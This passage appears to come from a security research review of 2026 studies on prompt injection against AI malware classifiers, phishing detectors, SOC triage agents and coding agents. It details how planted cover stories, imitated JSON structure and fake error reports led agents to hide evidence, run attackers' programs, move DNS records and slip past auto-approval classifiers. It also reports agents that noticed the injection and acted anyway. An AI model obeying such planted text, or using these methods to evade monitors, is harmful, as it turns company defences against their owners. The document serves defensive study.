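*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on malware classification. An AI malware analyzer usually judges a program from details that other software has extracted, such as readable text, file information and the operating system functions the program uses, rather than from its raw bytes. The researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs and added a block of text to each. The text never runs, but it presents the program as part of a security product, which would have legitimate reasons to record the screen or monitor the keyboard.

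Gemini 2.5 Pro originally classified 35 of the 50 programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Adding direct override text to the same programs changed none of its verdicts to benign.

The story worked best when it explained the suspicious behavior. In a simpler version of the test, 40% of the malicious programs were judged benign with a vague claim that they were academic samples, compared with 83% with the security-product story. The story was less successful with Linux malware because much of it targeted small internet-connected devices and didn't look like security software; 16 of 40 samples passed as benign. Choi and colleagues did not change the programs' executable code, but they did not run the altered files to confirm that they still worked.

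GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of the 35 programs benign. However, GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way, which could move a file down an analyst's queue. The attack may not account for all of these ratings. The 35 programs were the ones Gemini had judged malicious, and the other two models may have rated some of them lower even before the change. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs "suspicious" both before and after it.

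The cover story also lowered the models' stated confidence even when the label stayed the same. When GPT-5.5 Pro kept the label "malicious", its confidence fell by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's fell by 0.02. A monitor that records only labels wouldn't capture these drops, although it's unclear whether such small changes would affect an analyst's decision.

Text planted in a web page can also mislead AI phishing detectors. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built 2,000 fake login pages, one for each combination of ten well-known brands, 25 planted messages and eight places to put the message, some of them invisible to a human visitor. Without the planted text, four models recognized every page as phishing. With it, and a minimal prompt that only asked whether the site was phishing, the attack success rate ranged from 39.9% for GPT-5 to 84.7%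 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Claims that the page was for research, education or security training worked best overall, succeeding 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. A more detailed prompt reduced GPT-5's overall failure rate to 10.1% but raised Grok 4 Fast's from 65.1% to 76.2%.

Koide and colleagues counted any answer other than a valid "phishing" verdict as a success for the attacker, including refusals and output that other software couldn't read. As with unfinished alerts, how much a refusal or unreadable output helps a real attacker depends on whether the company's system then passes the page to a person or lets it through.

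The researchers repeated the test on 25 real phishing pages, which all the models had correctly identified beforehand. The attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time against GPT-5 with the minimal prompt. The repeat test used a smaller selection of attacks, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 39.9%, but it shows that the attacks also work on real pages.

### Attackers who can try again

A fixed set of planted texts can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can change a text that fails. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite against both fixed texts and an attacker who could change them. The alerts came from a simulated company of 200 people, with systems modeled on Google's public descriptions of its own. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events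 and background on the people and machines involved. Its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data.

Fixed commands to classify the activity as benign or to ignore previous instructions had almost no effect. Flash-lite closed one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

Canale then used another language model as the attacker. This model wrote text for fields an intruder could control, such as a program's command line or the stated reason for using a privilege. It received only the verdict and could revise the text after a failed attempt.

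| Model reading the alerts | Cases in the test | Closed without planted text | Others closed at the first attempt | Others closed after all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 46 | 19 | 22% | 56% (up to eight attempts) |
| Gemini 4 | 28 | 4 | 17% | 17% (up to four attempts) |

The successful texts were cover stories. One said that reliability engineers had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent fix. Telling a model to ignore instructions in the logs doesn't help, because that text contains no instruction. The model also can't ignore all such explanations, because the same one could be true in the next alert.

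Gemini 4 did considerably better than flash-lite, but 17% is only about four of 24 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. The attacker was also a small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do better. But the attacker saw every verdict, whereas an outsider usually can't tell whether a SOC has closed an alert. Practicing on a private copy of the model would solve this problem only if the victim's instructions and background information led to verdicts similar to the copy's.

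Repeated attempts also create a measurement problem, because some models give different answers to the same question. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested Jev, a fast commercial model released in September 2026. Jev reads a web request and returns a probability, which the system uses to close the request or escalate it for closer examination. The researchers used attack types they had left out when setting the system's thresholds. A search program edited each attack and used Jev's probability to decide what to try next.

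Within 300 queries, the search got 43% of the attacks past Jev. When the researchers resubmitted the successful requests, Jev escalated them 60% of the time. An attacker who prepared requests this way and sent each one once could therefore expect about 17% of the attacks to get through (43% × 40%). The attacker could send more copies, but each one that Jev escalates gives the defenders another chance to notice.

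Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, always gives the same answer to the same request, so the 26% of attacks that the search got past it within 150 queries kept getting past it. Clef also escalated 97% of harmless requests when Kisielewicz and colleagues padded them with meaningless parameters. An attacker could use this to flood the slower system with work without sending any recognizable attack.

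### Real attacks that models dismiss without planted text

A model can also close alerts about real attacks when there is no planted text. In Canale's main triage test, which had none, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack.

One attack can cause several alerts, so closing one alert doesn't necessarily hide the attack. Canale therefore also counted the attacks that had no open alert left. Of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, 12 (about 31%) disappeared from the analysts' queue. The intruders didn't need to know about the AI to benefit from it. The simulation contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would face, so the rate could be different for a more realistic mix.

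Flash-lite mistakenly closed 19 of 46 cases before the simulated attacker did anything. Without this baseline, researchers would have attributed all 19 errors to the planted text.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that the same model, used as an email assistant, could detect nearly all phishing or almost none, depending on its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Some of the better prompts told the model to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the email's link. These prompts lost up to half of their ability to catch phishing when the attacker registered a domain so that the two matched. The attacker had to know which clue the model relied on, but didn't need to plant any instructions.

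### Real logs and human readers

Synthetic logs leave out some obstacles an attacker would face. For example, a real system might cut off the end of the attacker's cover story or change the formatting used to imitate structure. Seymour's tests on a production SIEM address this gap.

Real systems also contain records that could disprove a cover story. If a log contains a note that engineers authorized a debugging tool, the company's change records should include a matching request. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an AI system starts with one alert and searches a live SIEM for supporting evidence. Adding false explanations to a test like this would show whether models check them or simply accept them.

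It's harder to say what a human analyst would catch. Pandey and Bhujang scored the model's output without measuring whether analysts believed it.

Checking the model's explanation may not help much. *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster that Wilson presented at DEF CON 34, describes tests of a triage agent in which each trial altered one piece of evidence. Changing a single field could change the verdict, but the agent's reasoning remained coherent and looked sound. Wilson recommends that security teams monitor silently closed alerts first. An alert that the AI escalates by mistake will reach a person who can correct the error, but one that it closes may never reach anyone.

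## Experiments on AI agents that run commands

When a model only labels or summarizes alerts, a successful attack does harm only if somebody relies on the model's wrong answer, but an agent with tools can do the harm directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes this problem for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Text that the agent reads, such as a log line or a ticket field, can become a command that it runs with its own credentials.

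To run a command, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and the values to give it, such as the name of a computer to isolate. The orchestration layer then carries out the request. An attacker therefore needs only some influence over which tool call the model writes, not the agent's password.

An attack can fail at several points. The model might recommend a harmful action without requesting it, or request it and be refused. Some experiments stop at the recommendation and others at the request, and very few let the action take effect. Much of the evidence comes from agents that repair faults in cloud systems. These agents read logs similar to those SOC agents read, but they have a different job.

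### Commands planted in cloud logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested whether AI debugging agents would run a command because it appeared as a recommendation in a log. The attacker could be any user of a company's application. If their input causes an error, the application often copies that input into the error message, so the attacker can put text in the logs without access to the company's cloud account.

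The benchmark has 42 items in five kinds of cloud record: application logs, logs from small cloud functions, error reports, output from automated software builds, and records of account activity. A command is planted in 32 of them. Some would widen an account's permissions, copy data out or change settings, and six are attempts at remote code execution, in which a machine runs code the attacker chose. The other ten are harmless controls. They contain realistic errors, and some list commands that engineers had already used to resolve an incident.

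Each agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran. Shah tested eight models on every item five times, which gave 160 attack trials per model. In the main test, Shah told the agent in its instructions that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless controls |
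|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Llama issued dangerous commands in nearly half of the harmless control trials, so it seems to act on almost any command it finds in a log. Shah points out that such an agent is dangerous even without an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often in the controls than under attack, so its 15.6% rate is not evidence that the attack worked. The 8.8% rate is better evidence of that, because those commands exactly matched the planted ones.

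Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command and did nothing dangerous on the controls, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of attack trials. The planted text may have pushed it toward riskier actions. Some of those commands may also have been reasonable, since Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not check how accurate the patterns were.

Noticing an attack didn't reliably stop a model from acting on it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the planted text more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did (in 128 trials, compared with 115), yet of the two, only Opus issued planted commands. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but then issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system.

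Official-looking text worked better than crude orders, as did the cover stories that fooled malware classifiers. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials. In another test, the log presented a command as part of a standard procedure, and GPT-4o issued it in all five trials. Devstral's output justified one such command on the grounds that the logs documented the resolution.

Six of the eight models issued commands for remote code execution. Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials each, and the two Claude models never did. Shah also tried more forcefully instructing agents to carry out any fix they identified. The number of trials with these commands rose from 22 to 28 for GPT-4o but fell from 29 to 19 for Llama, and Shah doesn't explain why. Telling agents to report problems without fixing them reduced the number to nearly zero for every model except Llama.

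These agents could attempt any command, which many companies would not allow, so Shah treats the results as an upper limit for agents with fewer tools. Shah did not test any commercial debugging agent.

### A harmful fix that looks like the right one

An attacker can also get an agent to choose a harmful action without giving it any instructions. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, studied agents that diagnose faults in a company's software and propose or apply repairs. The attacker plants a false cause in the logs, along with a fix that weakens the system. Together they look like a complete answer, because the agent's task is to find a cause and a fix.

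The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success without doing what its designers wanted, whereas here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

Pasquini and colleagues automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom, which needs no access beyond the target's public website or programming interface. The attacker first finds out what software the target runs and picks a harmful fix that would be plausible for it. The tool then sends many faulty requests containing the false explanation, and the application logs the errors along with that text. Enough errors also set off an alert that starts the agent.

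The alert and the planted text therefore support each other. The attacker caused real errors, which the agent can confirm from other records, and only the planted explanation for them is false.

The experiments used three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. Each ran with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to do one of three things:

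- install software from a source the attacker controls
- downgrade a program to a version with a known security hole
- change a setting so that the system is less secure.

This made 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times. On average, the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

The agent's design made little difference to the attack's success rate (91% versus 89%). The attack worked 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. Downgrades had the highest success rate of the three fixes, at 93%, probably because a downgrade is a common repair for a real fault.

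The success rate also varied by application, at 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. On the hotel system, the attacker could plant text only in records of web addresses, and their encoding garbled it. On the shop, AIOpsDoom produced only about 5.5 planted entries for every 100 requests, compared with 75 on the social network. The small difference in success between the shop and the social network suggests that an agent doesn't need to find many copies of the false explanation.

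To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers kept the harmful fix but put standard prompt-injection text in front of it, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. They tried ten versions on the model and route into the logs that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent recognized the log entries as malicious in 53.6% of these runs and ignored them in most of the others. Because the model, route and fix were the same as before, this is good evidence that the plausible explanation made the earlier attacks work.

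The attack also worked when the agent ran on a schedule instead of in response to an alert. It succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against the agent design and model that had resisted best.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's fix. Another language model compared the agent's proposal with the attacker's fix, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The 90% figure is therefore not the rate at which an attacker would break into a company, because the fix still has to run and the attacker has to exploit the result.

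An engineer who must approve the fix might reject it, but the agents made this less likely by adding true details to the false explanation. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and cited it as part of the cause. An engineer who checked that detail would find it correct and might trust the rest.

The applications had no other faults during these tests. If a database had really failed during an attack, the agent would have had evidence pointing to a different cause, and the attack might have worked less often. The researchers also assumed that the company had not prepared for this attack. When they repeated the tests with their own filter, AIOpsShield, it stopped every attack.

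Pasquini and colleagues argue that the technique would readily transfer to AI-run SOCs, which also investigate alerts by reading logs, but they leave testing this to future research. The argument is plausible, though a SOC agent might be harder to fool because its job is to detect attacks, and a burst of faulty requests looks like one. The false answer would have to resemble a security response, such as blocking a particular address, rather than a repair.

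### A forensic agent misled by the evidence it collects

One experiment did use a security tool, Velociraptor, which collects evidence from many computers and can run commands on them. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Nakajima attacked an AI agent that connected to Velociraptor through MCP to investigate computers after a suspected break-in.

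The attacker in this study has already taken over one Windows computer, so they start from a much stronger position than a website visitor. They can plant text in places an outsider can't reach, such as a scheduled task, which tells Windows to run a program at a set time. Investigators routinely check scheduled tasks because intruders use them to stay on a machine after it restarts.

Velociraptor's findings reach the model in JSON, which uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each piece of data begins and ends. Nakajima's planted text included characters that imitated the end of the data, followed by an instruction written as if it came from an administrator. Similar imitated structure corrupted nearly all of Pandey and Bhujang's undefended summaries. Nakajima doesn't report a test of the instruction without the imitated ending, so it's unclear how much the ending contributed.

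Nakajima demonstrated three uses for this attack:

- **Hide.** The agent reported that it had found no threat, although the malicious task was in the data it had collected. In a second version, the attacker put the text in a web server's response, and the agent overlooked suspicious network traffic.
- **Mislead.** The agent reported a legitimate browser-update task as suspicious and made up detailed reasons.
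- **Exploit.** The agent used Velociraptor to run the attacker's program with Velociraptor's elevated privileges. In other demonstrations, it ran a program on a connected Linux computer and sent data to a server the attacker controlled.

The exploit demonstrations are the most alarming because the investigation could give an intruder more access than they already had. An intruder who controls one computer would normally have to find a way into the next, but Velociraptor is already connected to both.

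The agent was more likely to treat a direct request to run an unknown program as suspicious. Nakajima avoided this by planting a request for something an investigator might reasonably do and placing further instructions in the result. A check that examines only the first piece of planted text would miss the harmful part. The agent had administrator privileges in these demonstrations. A more restricted role would have prevented the exploits but not the hidden evidence or false leads.

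Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding evidence. The test used four models, four wordings of the analyst's request and 50 trials of each combination, or 800 trials in total. The success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

Qwen3-235B never hid the evidence when the analyst asked for an answer in a fixed JSON format, but it hid it every time with two of the less formal requests. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate ranged from 12% to 96% depending on the wording. A more casual request did not always raise the failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 34% of the time when asked for a brief review and never with the most casual wording.

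In the abstract for Black Hat's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), Nakajima argues that the risk arises whenever companies connect forensic tools to autonomous agents, whichever tools they use. The warning is reasonable because other forensic tools also collect text that intruders wrote, but the measurements come from only one tool and one type of evidence, scheduled tasks.

Nakajima favored models that companies can run on their own machines, because forensic data is often too sensitive to send to an outside service. Companies that do the same may not be using the models that best resist planted text.

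### Turning automated response against the company

Attackers can also use an agent's response tools to make the company's own defenses cause the damage. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) gives the example of an agent that isolates a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. This can stop people across the company from logging in, whereas isolating a laptop inconveniences only one employee. An agent could also block the server that looks up domain names to stop an intruder from smuggling data through those lookups, but most of the network would stop working too.

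An outage like this would help an attacker who wants to disrupt the company, demand money or keep the security team busy during another attack, but it would be of little use to a thief who wants to stay unnoticed.

Nguyen (2026) calls this kind of attack "actuator hijacking", after the actuator, the part of a machine that produces movement. The attack targets systems in which a language model reads logs and then blocks addresses, isolates computers or changes firewall rules without a person's approval. The attacker has no access to the SOC and only needs to cause activity that a monitored computer will log.

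Nguyen tested eight scenarios on a deployed system whose model could change firewall rules. Without defenses, the attacker's text led to a harmful action in three. In one, the system blocked the network gateway, the device that connects a local network to other networks.

Three of eight is too small a sample to estimate how often such attacks would succeed, and Nguyen used only one model and one installation. The study is valuable mainly because the harmful actions took effect. Shah intercepted the agents' commands and Pasquini and colleagues scored proposals, so neither study shows that this final step works.

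Addington's own experiment was larger but less realistic. It used 50 synthetic incidents, including ten with planted instructions and five with forged logs that implicated the company's own machines. An agent based on GPT-4 took wrong or destructive actions in 22% of the trials in these two groups and in 14% of trials with harmless but unusual activity. Ordinary mistakes may therefore account for much of the 22%.

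Another of Addington's results is hard to reconcile with the 22% figure for an agent with no protection, which amounts to only about three of the 15 cases. Eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded when most of a protective system was on but one check was disabled. An agent with no protection should do at least as badly. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

An attacker may not need to plant instructions if the agent already overreacts. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested agents in a simulated break-in that began with a phishing email and progressed toward data theft. The agents could search logs, read emails, isolate computers, block domains and reset user accounts, and had up to 15 steps to investigate and respond. The experiment ran 40 episodes with each of four models.

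All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against innocent computers, domains or accounts. GPT-5.2 did this in 82.5% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest rate, in 45%. Depending on the model, only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions came after the agent had looked up trusted evidence about the target. On average, GPT-5.2 first acted at about step 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about step 11.

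Barnes measured the effect of planted text separately. An agent failed if it made a tool call containing a detail, such as a domain name, that had appeared only in the planted text. Agents failed in 0% to 7% of episodes when the planted text was an obvious command, and in 15% to 25% when it fitted the incident. They failed in 0% to 10% of episodes with more complex attacks, including some in several languages.

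The wrong actions were much more common than these failures, so many of those actions were probably ordinary overreactions. Barnes can't show this conclusively because every scenario contained planted text. The instructions also listed each response tool with an example of its use, which may have encouraged the agents to act.

If real agents overreact this readily, an attacker could create suspicious activity that points to an important server and let the agent draw the wrong conclusion. A filter for planted instructions would have nothing to remove. Addington's five forged-log cases come close to testing this, but Addington combined their results with those for planted instructions.

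### Why the success rates differ

These studies counted different things as success:

| Study | What counted as success for the attacker | Result without added defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | The agent issued the planted command word for word | 0% to 86.2%, by model |
| Pasquini and colleagues | The agent proposed the attacker's fix | 82% to 97%, by application |
| Nakajima | The agent hid malicious evidence | 0% to 100%, by model and request |
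| Nguyen | The system carried out a harmful action | 3 of 8 scenarios |
| Barnes | A tool call used details found only in planted text | 0% to 25%, by model and type of text |

The definition of a successful attack can more than double the reported success rate. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested models on several SOC tasks using evidence with planted text, and counted every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. By that measure, the attack on alert triage succeeded 53.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. But the model also made mistakes on clean evidence. Counting only the cases it had gotten right without the planted text, the rate was 21.9%.

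The same study shows why rates for different tasks are hard to compare. Across four models, the attacker succeeded in 26.6% to 56.3% of triage cases but only 6.25% to 12.5% of cases in which the model recommended a response. A triage answer had to match the correct severity exactly, while a recommended response passed if it contained at least one correct action and no unsafe ones. The easier test for responses may explain much of the gap, so the gap is not clear evidence that models are harder to mislead about actions than about labels.

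Two of the studies tested GPT-4o and got very different results. The model issued Shah's planted commands in 52.5% of trials and proposed Pasquini and colleagues' harmful fixes in 96%. Shah included some crude overrides, which GPT-4o tends to resist, and counted only exact matches as successes. Pasquini and colleagues tailored every text to the fault under investigation and counted any equivalent fix. Both differences would make Pasquini and colleagues' rate higher than Shah's, even if GPT-4o were equally vulnerable in both settings.

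Permissions determine how much harm a successful attack can do. A restricted role would have stopped Nakajima's agent from running the attacker's program but not from hiding evidence, so a single success rate can't describe both risks.

Averaging the results would hide these differences. Even in Shah's study, which gave all eight models the same test, the average is about 33%. That is close to the result for Qwen3 Coder Next, but it would badly mislead a company that used Llama or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

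Each model's own average also depends on how many crude and how many disguised texts Shah wrote.

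## Demonstrations against commercial products

Researchers had assembled most of the agents in these experiments themselves. In the summer of 2026, two groups tried similar attacks on agents that companies already use. Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against misbehaving AI agents, planted text in services that collect software errors and firewall logs. Milanov and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, planted text in a software library that an agent was checking for security problems.

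Both groups attacked coding agents, mainly Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These programs read files, run commands and query outside services through MCP. Companies usually adopt them to write software, but engineers also ask them to investigate errors, review blocked requests and look for vulnerabilities. An agent doing those jobs reads text from outsiders, just as a SOC agent does.

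### A fake error report

Tenet's first attack, which it calls Agentjacking, goes through Sentry, a service that records software errors. When a company's web page fails in a visitor's browser, the page sends a report to the company's Sentry account. This requires a key, which is openly visible in the website's code by design, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The key lets its holder submit error reports but not read them. Anyone who copies it can send the company a report of an error that never happened.

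Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which a fake bug report contains a command presented as Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through MCP, takes the advice as genuine and runs the command, which installs the attacker's software. The software runs with the developer's privileges, so it can read their cloud keys and the addresses of private code.

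Tenet found 2,388 organizations whose public keys would let an attacker plant a fake error report in Sentry. The count doesn't show how many of them had connected an AI agent to Sentry. Without an agent, the fake report would only add a confusing entry to a list of errors.

More than 100 agents acted on errors that Tenet planted. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says the agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Muncaster gives neither the number of attempts nor a separate rate for each product, so readers can't tell which agent resisted best.

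Accounts of the test also differ. Tenet calls it "controlled testing", which suggests a laboratory, but according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, including one at a Fortune 100 technology firm. If so, the test involved agents with the settings and permissions that real companies had chosen for them.

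CPO Magazine reports that a single planted error took over all the coding agents at a company worth $250 billion. The title of Tenet's post, as the AI Now Institute cites it, mentions only one agent at that company, and this smaller claim is safer to rely on. CPO Magazine also says it is unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

### Why access controls had nothing to block

Tenet says the attack works because "every step is authorized". Sentry accepts error reports from anyone with the key. The developer is allowed to read the company's errors and has connected the agent to Sentry for that purpose. The agent has permission to run commands and routinely installs software packages. The command then runs under the developer's account and can access whatever the developer can.

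An access control checks whether an account may perform an action. It doesn't record why the agent chose that action, so it applies the same rule to a command the developer wanted and one that a stranger put in an error report.

Tenet also calls the attack "invisible to every security control", which is too strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Tenet's own advice to companies begins with blocking outbound network connections by default. Tenet says this alone prevents both the download of the attacker's software and the theft of data, and it is an old security control that has nothing to do with AI. However, controls that only check permissions would have found nothing wrong. Tenet sells software that monitors agents while they run, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize what other controls miss.

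### A blocked request that moves a company's domain

Tenet's founders, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, and its researcher Ron Bobrov presented a broader version, Ghostjacking, at DEF CON on August 9, 2026. It works through Sentry and also through Datadog, which companies use to monitor their systems, and Cloudflare, whose firewall screens requests to customers' websites.

The Cloudflare attack is the closest of the three to security operations, because the planted text arrives in a firewall log and takes effect when an analyst asks the agent about the log. The attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the request's user-agent field contains text that resembles security scanner output and describes a fault in the company's DNS records, which browsers and mail servers use to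 find where to send traffic for a domain. When someone asks the agent to review blocked requests, it changes the records so that the company's web visitors and email go to the attacker, then reports the problem as solved.

In Tenet's tests, the firewall blocked every malicious request, but Tenet told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked "9 times out of 10 against Claude Code". Claude Code ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, and Infosecurity Magazine says the tests used the setup Cloudflare recommends. Tenet's demonstration used Cursor, so the attack isn't limited to Claude Code.

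None of these accounts gives the number of attempts. If Tenet made only ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Even a 56% success rate would be alarming for an action that gives an attacker a company's email.

The result is surprising because the same model never issued a planted command in 160 trials of Shah's benchmark of debugging agents. The two tests used different agent software, and Shah's texts were fixed in advance, while Tenet could adjust its wording. SecurityWeek reports that in one laboratory test, Tenet had an AI agent write an attack on another agent, in separate sessions with memory turned off. The attacking agent used each refusal as a clue to wording the target would accept, until the target carried out the attack. It is unclear from the coverage whether the Cloudflare text came from this process.

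The Cloudflare attack also depends on what the agent is allowed to change. In SC Media's account, the Cursor agent had one connection for reading logs and another that could alter the company's settings. With only the log connection, the planted text might have misled the analyst but couldn't have moved the domain. Cloudflare (2026) describes a more limited arrangement in its own managed security service, where ordinary software collects the evidence and AI agents make recommendations to human analysts. Planted text could still distort a recommendation, but someone would have to act on it.

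Blocking unknown outbound connections would help less against this attack than against Agentjacking. The agent changes the records through the connection to Cloudflare that the company has already approved, and doesn't need to download anything or contact the attacker.

### One agent vouching for another

The Datadog attack resembles the original Agentjacking. Websites often expose a Datadog key meant for code that runs in a visitor's browser, and an attacker can use it to create a false urgent alert containing a command. When an engineer asks the agent to check for errors, the agent runs the command. Tenet demonstrated this on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and reached cloud credentials, but the coverage gives no success rate.

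The new Sentry attack uses two AI agents, Cursor and Sentry's own Seer, which analyzes errors. SC Media reports that Seer read Tenet's fake error and included the attacker's fix in its analysis as its own finding. Cursor asked Sentry for information, received Seer's analysis and ran the attacker's software.

Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл*, points out that the second agent never received the attacker's original text directly. This makes the attack harder to filter. A company could tell its coding agent to distrust outside error reports, and the agent might follow that rule but still trust a diagnosis from Sentry's own software, because the first agent's diagnosis doesn't show where the advice originally came from.

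SOC products that pass work between agents could have the same weakness. If a triage agent summarizes a log for a response agent, the response agent may be unable to tell which parts of the summary came from an intruder. Tenet didn't test such a product. It expects other combinations to be vulnerable, including Splunk, a widely used SIEM, connected to a system that builds software.

### What the vendors changed

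Sentry's response is the best documented, though most of the account comes from Tenet. Forkast reports that Tenet told Sentry about Agentjacking on June 3 and that Sentry's leadership acknowledged the findings the same day. Sentry declined to change the underlying design and called the problem "technically not defensible", apparently meaning that it couldn't prevent the attack from its side. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry recommends middleware, software that sits between the service and the agent, as the only defense.

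By June 12, Sentry had also added a filter that blocks one string of text. The filter stops Tenet's test and exact copies of it, but an attacker can get around the filter by using different text.

Sentry's main argument is reasonable, because visitors' browsers can't report errors unless the key is public, and Sentry can't know whether a crash really happened. But Sentry does control how an error report reaches an agent. Muncaster reports that the planted text kept its formatting through Sentry's MCP server, so it looked identical to Sentry's own template. Removing formatting from text that outsiders submit would remove that resemblance, although an agent might still believe the false explanation.

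Tenet notified Datadog on June 17, according to Antipov, and Cloudflare in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Neither article quotes a reply from either company, and neither do SC Media or SecurityWeek. Tenet says it reported everything and vendors fixed what they could before the talk. It also says the platforms accept that they can't fix the general weakness at their end, but this is Tenet's summary of their position.

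Before the presentation, Anthropic did confirm and fix a different flaw that Tenet had found. It let a malicious document get data past the network restrictions in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic fixed the flaw without a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, so a company that relies on CVEs could have missed it.

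The Claude Desktop flaw was an ordinary bug in which a check accepted something it should have rejected, and one correction fixed it. In the three platform attacks, each service delivered the text it was supposed to deliver. A fix would have to change how the agent treats that text or what the agent is allowed to do afterward, and the platform doesn't fully control either.

### Hostile code in a security review

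In July 2026, Milanov and Khlaaf published Friendly Fire, which describes an attack on an AI agent doing defensive work. Companies build software partly from libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote, and an AI agent can review a library for security problems before anyone uses it. The researchers added hostile material to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations, and asked the agent in one sentence to perform security testing on it. The agent ran the attacker's program on the machine where it was working.

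The AI Now Institute lists the products and settings in unusual detail:

| Agent | Versions | Models | Approval setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

The researchers installed both agents on Linux without plugins, MCP connections or custom configuration. In the two approval settings, an AI classifier decides which commands can run immediately and which need a person's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI offer these settings as a safer alternative to letting the agent run anything. A busy security team is also likely to choose them, since stricter settings often interrupt a long review to request approval. In this attack, the agents ran the hostile program without asking for approval.

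Milanov and Khlaaf published no success rates. They say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", and acknowledge that results can vary with the model's randomness, the user's machine and vendors' changes. Several successes could come from an attack that works 95% of the time or 30% of the time, so a company can't use this study to decide which of the two agents is safer.

In the study, an attack designed for Sonnet 4.6 also worked on the other three models without changes. This suggests that the weakness is not specific to one model or one company's training, and that an attacker may not need to know which agent the victim uses.

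In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 detected that something in the library was out of place but ran the program anyway. Shah's debugging agents likewise identified planted text and still acted on it. When asked directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, neither Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.5 found it, so a team that relied on that question as a precaution would have gone ahead with the review.

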